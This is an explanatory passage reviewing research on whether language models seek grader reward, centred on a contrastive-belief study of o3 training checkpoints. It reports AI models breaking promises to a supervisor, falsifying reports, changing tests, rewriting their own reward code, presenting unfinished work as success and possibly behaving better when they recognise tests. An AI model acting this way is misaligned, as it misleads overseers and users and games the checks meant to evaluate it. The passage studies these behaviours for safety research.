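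*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the best study so far on this question. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of synthetic articles, memos and papers and trained models on them until the models treated the contents as fact. They did this instead of putting the grader's preferences in the prompt because models often recognise such prompts as tests.

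They trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, so the models had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. The grader and users had to have different preferences because, in earlier trials, a model that learned one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

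To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership, and tried to recover each model's target. The method worked well for two, but the model trained to please the user seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, which is plausible, but small gaps in favour of the grader still warrant some caution.

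They then tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. The preference for the grader's style, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents.

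The team also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that finishing the task earns reward roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

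This study largely separates the three hypotheses. A fixed habit would have produced the same behaviour under both beliefs. A model whose only goal was to finish tasks would have broken its promise whatever the grader rewarded. Another style tested, the choice between single and double quotation marks, does not affect whether a program works, so the late checkpoint's behaviour is hard to explain by a goal such as working code. The best explanation is that the model acted on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

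Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, but their definition is looser than Turner's. The late checkpoint came close to meeting Turner's test, because it usually gave up the task when it believed that honesty earned reward. But it may have been honest for other reasons, and the early checkpoint also kept its promise 76% of the time under that belief. The experiment also gave the models no chance to take over the reward signal itself. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic had tested that in 2024 by training a model on increasingly serious forms of cheating. The model then rewrote its own reward code in well under 1% of trials.

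The study also can't show whether the models value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to themselves. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not follow such an obvious hint, because that would reveal that it is misaligned. Another replies that such a model risks little by following the hint, since developers rarely respond to this sort of misbehaviour with heavy retraining. There isn't yet enough evidence to decide between them.

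Training that rewards hacking seems to make models more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained two models in coding environments where changing the tests earned reward, and Højmark and colleagues compared them with the originals. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style between the two opposite beliefs rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the models had learned something broader than those hacks.

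Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader. When researchers steered the model away from this representation during training, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that the model uses what it knows about the grader and does not act from habit alone.

The main results come from a single training run, mostly short programming tasks, and checkpoints that OpenAI never released. The released o3 followed the hint in the toy environment less often than the late checkpoint did. Safety training may have removed some of the tendency, or it may have taught the model to recognise tests and behave better in them.

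### Habits in everyday use

People who work with the released models often see behaviour that looks less calculated. *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical 2026 essay, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that most everyday faults are of the first kind. For example, Claude Opus models sometimes present unfinished work as a success. If a user explains that this is unwelcome, the model will agree and then do it again. A model trying to please the user, or even to please a careless judge, should change its behaviour once it learns what that person wants.

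This is good evidence of habit, but it comes from individual users' experience, not controlled tests. A researcher who studied o3's reasoning about graders replied that the contrastive-belief results show models adapting to what they think a grader wants. The essay's writer had already accepted those results, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how often models do this outside tests and training.

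Both may be right about the same model. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the task, so a model might reason about graders when it sees software tests and rely on habit in conversation. Another participant in the discussion suggested that this happens because a model can guess what a simple grader checks and aim at that. Guessing is harder when a grader applies many criteria to a realistic request, and the easiest way to score well may then be to do what the user wants. If so, reward-seeking is most likely to appear in coding tasks with automatic tests, which is also where researchers have looked for it most.
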